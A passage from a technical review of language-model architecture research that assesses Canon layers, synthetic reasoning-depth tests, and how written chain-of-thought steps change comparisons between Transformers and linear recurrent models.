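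LlamaCanon also recalled facts better than the plain Transformer. With 4,000 tokens of background, the 1.3-billion-parameter LlamaCanon scored 93.1%, compared with 39.8% for the Transformer. At that length, the full prompt can exceed the 4,096 tokens the models trained on, so much of the difference may come from how well they handle texts longer than those in training. Using less RoPE also improved performance on longer texts in Part 4.1, so Canon layers can't account for all of the difference.

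### The untested prediction about reasoning depth

On the two-hop version of the birth-year test, guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Even without background text, every design except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored within 5 percentage points of that. Allen-Zhu tried adding three worked examples to the prompt and removing the instructions, but neither made a noticeable difference.

The two 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%. With 1,000 questions, that is about eleven standard errors from guessing, too large a gap to be a sampling accident. The linear models of that size didn't improve, so the result weakly supports the prediction from Depo. However, a model could score 50% by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. Most of the advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background. Canon layers, which made the largest difference to depth on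 Depo, made no obvious difference here.

Allen-Zhu doesn't count the result as a confirmation. The claim that Transformers with Canon layers reason two to four times as deeply as linear models still rests on the synthetic tasks.

### One author for the predictions and the tests

Allen-Zhu made the predictions, designed several of the tests and trained the models. But the prediction about Transformers appeared publicly in Part 4.1 on 2 May 2025, less than three months before Allen-Zhu released the 16 large Transformers.

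It is less certain that the claim about GLA and GDN came before the large-scale results. Allen-Zhu added the GDN experiments in the second version of Part 4.1, and the current version mentions preliminary runs at 1 to 8 billion parameters that agreed with the synthetic results. Part 4.2, which lists the predictions, appeared in November 2026. All the results were public by December 2025, so Allen-Zhu knew the outcomes when choosing which predictions to list.

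The runs also vary the learning rate instead of the random seed. Allen-Zhu chose this because each run is expensive and a second learning rate tests whether a result holds in a second run. Transformers with Canon layers did better than those without them in all eight comparisons at equal learning rates. If the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. But runs of the same size and budget share a seed and a data order, so the evidence is weaker than eight separate repetitions would give. It is still enough to support the Canon result, though differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points between linear models would need separate repetitions.

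Taking each benchmark's best score across learning rates slightly favors the linear models at the two smaller sizes, where they had three learning rates and the Transformers had two. If a benchmark score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of three runs is on average about 0.3 points higher than the best of two. GLA5 with Canon layers led LlamaCanon by 0.4 points at 3 billion parameters, so most of that lead could come from the extra learning rate.

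Other researchers can check some of this work. Allen-Zhu published the code, training recipes and curves for all 64 runs. The Transformer weights are also public, so anyone can test those models on new questions. Testing the linear models further would require retraining them, because their weights are not public.

### Short convolutions in Inkling and Marin

Allen-Zhu reports that two much larger models have added short convolutions since Part 4.1 was published. Both are mixture-of-experts Transformers, and descriptions of each confirm that it uses short convolutions.

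Marin 535B-A23B comes from an Open Athena project that trains language models in public. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and its pretraining on 18 trillion tokens finished on 5 November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists short convolutions on the keys, the attention output and the MLP output, which cover four tokens, as Canon layers do.

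The other is Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The Hugging Face launch post, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), describes a short convolution that combines each token's vector with those of the tokens just before it, leaving less local processing for attention and the experts. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that every block contains such convolutions, and Allen-Zhu adds that they act on the keys and values and on the outputs of attention and the MLP.

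Neither model has a convolution inside the MLP, the position Part 4.1 calls point D. Allen-Zhu had also left out point D when testing mixture-of-experts models.

These choices are modest evidence that short convolutions are worth the training time they add. Dial explains that the team had a fixed number of GPUs and a December deadline, so how efficiently a design used the hardware mattered more than how efficiently it learned. The team therefore had good reason to drop any component that slowed training for little benefit. But both models combine the convolutions with many other changes, so their final quality doesn't show how much the convolutions contributed. Marin has a newer optimiser and extra gates, and Inkling learns its own position encoding instead of using RoPE. Short convolutions are also older than Part 4.1, so their use in these models doesn't show that the synthetic tasks led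 anyone to them.

Controlled comparisons are more informative, and the one by Tian and colleagues also favoured short convolutions. However, *Raven (Part-2)* calls the usual convolution "a holdover that helps capture local context" and omits it from its recurrent model, which has versions with 400 and 800 million parameters.

### What would count against a synthetic ranking?

Allen-Zhu first used real text to check the synthetic tasks, but now argues that the synthetic tasks are better for telling architectures apart. On this view, when two designs score the same after training on text, the experiment may have been too insensitive to separate them. The results for Canon layers support this, since their benefit in Transformers could not be distinguished from noise at academic scale. Allen-Zhu also expects that a model trained at a large enough scale to learn two-hop reasoning would still fail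 to learn three-hop reasoning.

The argument is sound for tests on which every model scores at chance. But a puzzle can separate two designs sharply and still measure something that makes no difference to a language model. In the *Olmo Hybrid* experiments, for example, allowing negative eigenvalues took GDN from chance to near-perfect state tracking, yet changed almost nothing on real text. Insensitive real-text tests could also explain that result, but the same explanation could be used to defend any synthetic ranking, including one that puts the LSTM ahead of the Transformer.

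It also creates a problem for the claim that GLA5 matches GDN2. The claim predicts no difference, so an insensitive test would appear to confirm it even if it were false. Equal scores can be read as a tie in one case and as a sign of a weak test in another only if there is separate evidence that the test works. The same runs provide some evidence of this, because they showed GDN2's lead when neither model had Canon layers, most clearly in the training loss and at the smaller sizes.

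The results could have contradicted the recall prediction. With 2,000 tokens of background, the models' scores ranged from below 50% to above 97%, so the test could clearly separate good designs from bad ones. If the linear models had matched the Transformers, Allen-Zhu couldn't reasonably have argued that the test was too insensitive to show a difference.

A clear reversal would also be evidence against a ranking, because a weak test can obscure a difference but shouldn't consistently give the worse design a higher score. If a linear model reached 80% on the two-hop test while Transformers of the same size and training stayed near 33%, the ranking from Depo would be wrong for that setting. Mamba2's lower MMLU score with Canon layers is a small reversal of this kind, and it refutes the claim that Canon layers never hurt performance.

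Researchers could also make the predictions easier to refute by putting numbers on them in advance. Marin publishes its expected training loss before a large run, and Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that an earlier 129-billion-parameter model finished within 1% of its forecast. Predicting the loss of a single recipe is easier than predicting which of two architectures will learn a skill first, and researchers have so far used the synthetic tasks to predict only the direction of a difference, not its size. None of the tasks implied the 28% token saving, which became known only after the runs. A forecast for the next comparison could specify the test, the model size and the smallest difference that would count as confirmation.

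For reasoning depth, the most direct test would be to mix a small share of multi-hop problems, written in plain English, into a web corpus and train Transformers and linear models on it, all with Canon layers. If the models scored well above chance and the linear ones learned two and three hops as quickly as the Transformers, the ranking from Depo would have failed to carry over, and a lack of suitable training data could no longer explain why.

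## Does reasoning without written steps matter when models can write their steps out?

Depo forbids written steps, but current reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and their accuracy depends on these chains. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) erased the chains of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics fell by 52 to 82 points.

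Writing out the steps also makes Depo much easier. As Allen-Zhu acknowledges in Part 4.1, a model that writes down each node it reaches only has to make one-hop lookups. A design that can follow 16 hops internally might then have no advantage over one that can follow four, and a ranking by latent depth might not predict which design reasons better in practice.

### What written steps add in theory

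A Transformer's layers limit how many dependent operations it can do one after another. Writing out steps raises that limit because each written token becomes input for another pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a Transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can. This includes composing permutations of five items by writing one step per permutation, which a fixed-depth Transformer probably can't do at every length without written steps. The paper also reports training Transformers on this and other serial tasks. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers, while models that didn't needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

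How much a model gains from writing out steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that logarithmic growth adds little. If the steps grow in proportion to the input, a Transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which covers the ball-swapping form of state tracking. With polynomial growth, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that once a model writes at least as many steps as the input has tokens, even increasing the number of steps from r to r¹·⁰¹ makes new problems solvable. These results don't distinguish between models whose step counts differ by a constant factor, such as four.

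A model that can reliably do a single lookup can follow k links by writing out k steps. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) studies a single layer with hard attention, an idealised form that picks out positions instead of averaging over all of them. On long enough inputs, such a layer needs exactly k written steps for k lookups, no matter how many attention heads it has. Adding layers might reduce the number of written steps needed.

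Peng and colleagues had proved a similar bound for one layer of ordinary attention, where the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). For Depo's longest list and the layer size used earlier, this expression is about 0.17, so the bound is uninformative there. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the same kind of bound for a single state-space layer.

### Do internal and written steps multiply?

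Allen-Zhu answers the objection by arguing that internal hops per written step multiply with the number of steps, so four hops per step over eight steps make 32. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu writes more cautiously that a model with two hops per step "could, in principle, reason twice as deep" as a model with one.

The multiplication is correct only if the number of written steps is fixed, and that number usually isn't. A model that makes one hop per step can write 32 nodes instead of eight and reach the same answer. Internal depth then saves tokens but doesn't let the model answer new questions. The saving still matters, because every token requires another pass through the model and, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, uses up part of a finite context window.

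To make four hops per step, a model would also have to learn to write only every fourth node on the chain, and training on chains that name every node gives it no practice at this. The closest test comes from He and colleagues, who trained small Transformers, mostly with four layers, to multiply n elements of groups such as A5. Without written steps, the models could multiply short sequences, and deeper models could multiply longer ones, so a single pass can combine several updates. But when they trained models to write chains of different lengths, only those that wrote one step per element solved the task. This counts against the multiplication argument for state tracking. It is weaker evidence about following links, and a model with more than four layers might be able to skip some steps.

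Models trained on web text can also do very few hops internally between written steps. Even the best ones in Part 4.2 answered only about half of the two-hop birth-year questions. Such models would have to write out nearly every hop, so designs would differ mainly in how reliably they make a single lookup.

### A worked example with two levels of accuracy

That difference can be large. For example, with 2,000 tokens of background text, LlamaCanon scores 98.2% on the one-hop birth-year task, while GDN2 with Canon layers scores 68.2%. Suppose a chain of thought consists of lookups this hard, and each succeeds or fails independently.

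| Accuracy of one lookup | 8 written lookups | 32 written lookups | Accuracy needed at four hops per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| 68.2% | 5% | 0.0005% | 22% |

Writing the steps out makes the gap in retrieval matter more. A 30-point difference on one lookup grows to 81 points after eight lookups.

The last column shows when making four hops internally is more accurate than writing out each hop. A model that makes four hops at a time can finish 32 hops in eight steps, but it gains accuracy only if one four-hop step succeeds more often than four separate lookups all do. For the better model, that threshold is 0.982⁴, or 93%. If its four-hop accuracy were 80%, all eight steps would succeed only 17% of the time, compared with 56% for 32 single lookups.

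Reasoning models can also check their work. If a model made every lookup three times and accepted the majority answer, the better model's accuracy over 32 hops would rise from 56% to 97%, while the other's would reach only about 0.02%. Both figures are optimistic, because a model that misreads a passage once is likely to misread it the same way again.

### Matched 7-billion-parameter models with and without reasoning

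Few experiments compare architectures when the models can write out their steps. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled one. It compares Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has three GDN layers for every attention layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues built the hybrid to match Olmo 3 closely in size and training. Each architecture has an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which reasons in writing first.

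Written reasoning made far more difference than architecture. In one task, equal-mass particles collide in pairs and exchange velocities, and the model must give one particle's final velocity. Both Instruct models scored between 27% and 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. Both Think models were nearly perfect on the easier problems.

Writing out the steps also removed one gap between the architectures. On the pointer-and-bit task from *Olmo Hybrid*, the Transformer's Instruct version scored 43–53% and the hybrid's scored 32–43%. The two Think versions scored close to 100% on the smallest problems and declined as the problems grew, with no consistent difference between them.

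On three other tasks, the Think models did differ, and not always in the same direction:

| Task | Setting | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 32 particles, 32 collisions | 49% | 94% |
| Arithmetic with many named variables | 32 inputs, 32 layers of sums | 56% | 30% |
| Matching brackets | Best score | 67% | 79% |
| Matching brackets | Worst score | 22% | 38% |

The first two tasks had 1,000 problems per setting, so gaps of 45 and 26 points are too large to be sampling error. Rawat and colleagues suggest that recurrence helps with long chains of updates and attention helps with retrieving many separate values. The arithmetic result fits this well, since each sum can use any earlier variable. The collision result fits less well, because exchanging velocities is the same operation as swapping pointers, and neither architecture consistently led on the pointer task.

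The output limit may explain part of the collision result. The Think models could write at most 4,000 tokens. A model that rewrote all 32 velocities after each of 32 collisions would have fewer than four tokens for each of the 1,024 velocities. A model that wrote only the two velocities that changed would stay well under the limit. On the largest collision problems, the Transformer increasingly ran out of tokens before it gave an answer, and most failed chains on the five tasks seemed to be stuck in repetitive loops. This problem does not arise in most of the theory. In the formal models that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys, the number of written steps is generally set in advance, whereas a real model's own output determines when it stops.

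The two Think models may also have been trained differently after pretraining. Rawat and colleagues list the same three stages for both, ending in reinforcement learning, but the hybrid's name, "Think-SFT", suggests that it had only the first, supervised fine-tuning. With only one pair of models, differences in either direction could come from this difference in training.

### How long written reasoning stays accurate

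Errors may also become more likely as a chain gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave 12 models puzzles that required rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. A program applied each model's swaps and checked whether they produced the target order. Accuracy fell below 50% once puzzles needed 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17–42% by written reasoning and 76–94% when they could call an exact solver.

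Guo and colleagues fitted an error rate for GPT-4o of 2% per step, plus 0.1 percentage points for each step already in the chain. At this growing rate, the chance of an error-free chain falls to half after 22 steps, compared with 34 at a constant 2%.

If errors do grow in this way, internal depth improves accuracy as well as saving tokens. Under the fitted rates, a chain of 32 one-hop steps is free of errors about 31% of the time. A chain of eight four-hop steps would be free of errors about 46% of the time, even if each step were four times as likely to fail as a one-hop step at the same position. The shorter chain succeeds more often because it ends before the error rate has risen much.

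Guo and colleagues interpret the decline as a limit of the Transformer architecture, partly because fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. Other results make this doubtful. He and colleagues' four-layer Transformers, trained from scratch with written steps, solved state-tracking problems at every length up to 128. Three of the models in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* also stayed correct through 1,000 room swaps. Guo and colleagues' puzzles require a model to plan the swaps as well as track them, and the 12 models all date from 2025 or earlier. The 19-to-31-step limit therefore probably reflects how those models were trained and what the puzzles require, more than any limit of attention. None of the 12 was a recurrent model chosen for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a different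 architecture would stay accurate for longer.

### Which differences written steps remove

Written steps should remove most of the difference in Depo scores between Transformers with and without Canon layers. In some runs, that difference appeared only on questions that needed more than one hop. If both models could write every node, the plain Transformer should reach the same answers, though it would need more tokens than a model that could skip nodes. Writing steps also removes the theoretical limit that keeps fixed-depth Transformers from tracking state over sequences of arbitrary length, which removes much of the case for preferring recurrent models on such tasks.

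The gap between Transformers and linear recurrent models should largely remain when models write out their steps, because the linear models' single lookups are less reliable. Writing steps out doesn't repair a failed lookup or restore a link that the recurrent memory has lost. Depo's ranking of the two families also reflects the accuracy of single lookups, so it may hold for written reasoning too. There is little direct evidence, since Rawat and colleagues tested a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers but no purely recurrent model.

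Recurrent layers use less memory than full attention layers, and the difference grows as the chain of written steps gets longer. According to Merrill, Li and colleagues, a full attention layer with 32 heads stores 512 MiB of keys and values for a text of 32,000 tokens, while one of Olmo Hybrid's GDN layers stores about 1 MiB at any length. A recurrent or hybrid model could use some of the saved memory to write more steps or check its lookups, but this would help only if its individual lookups were already accurate enough.
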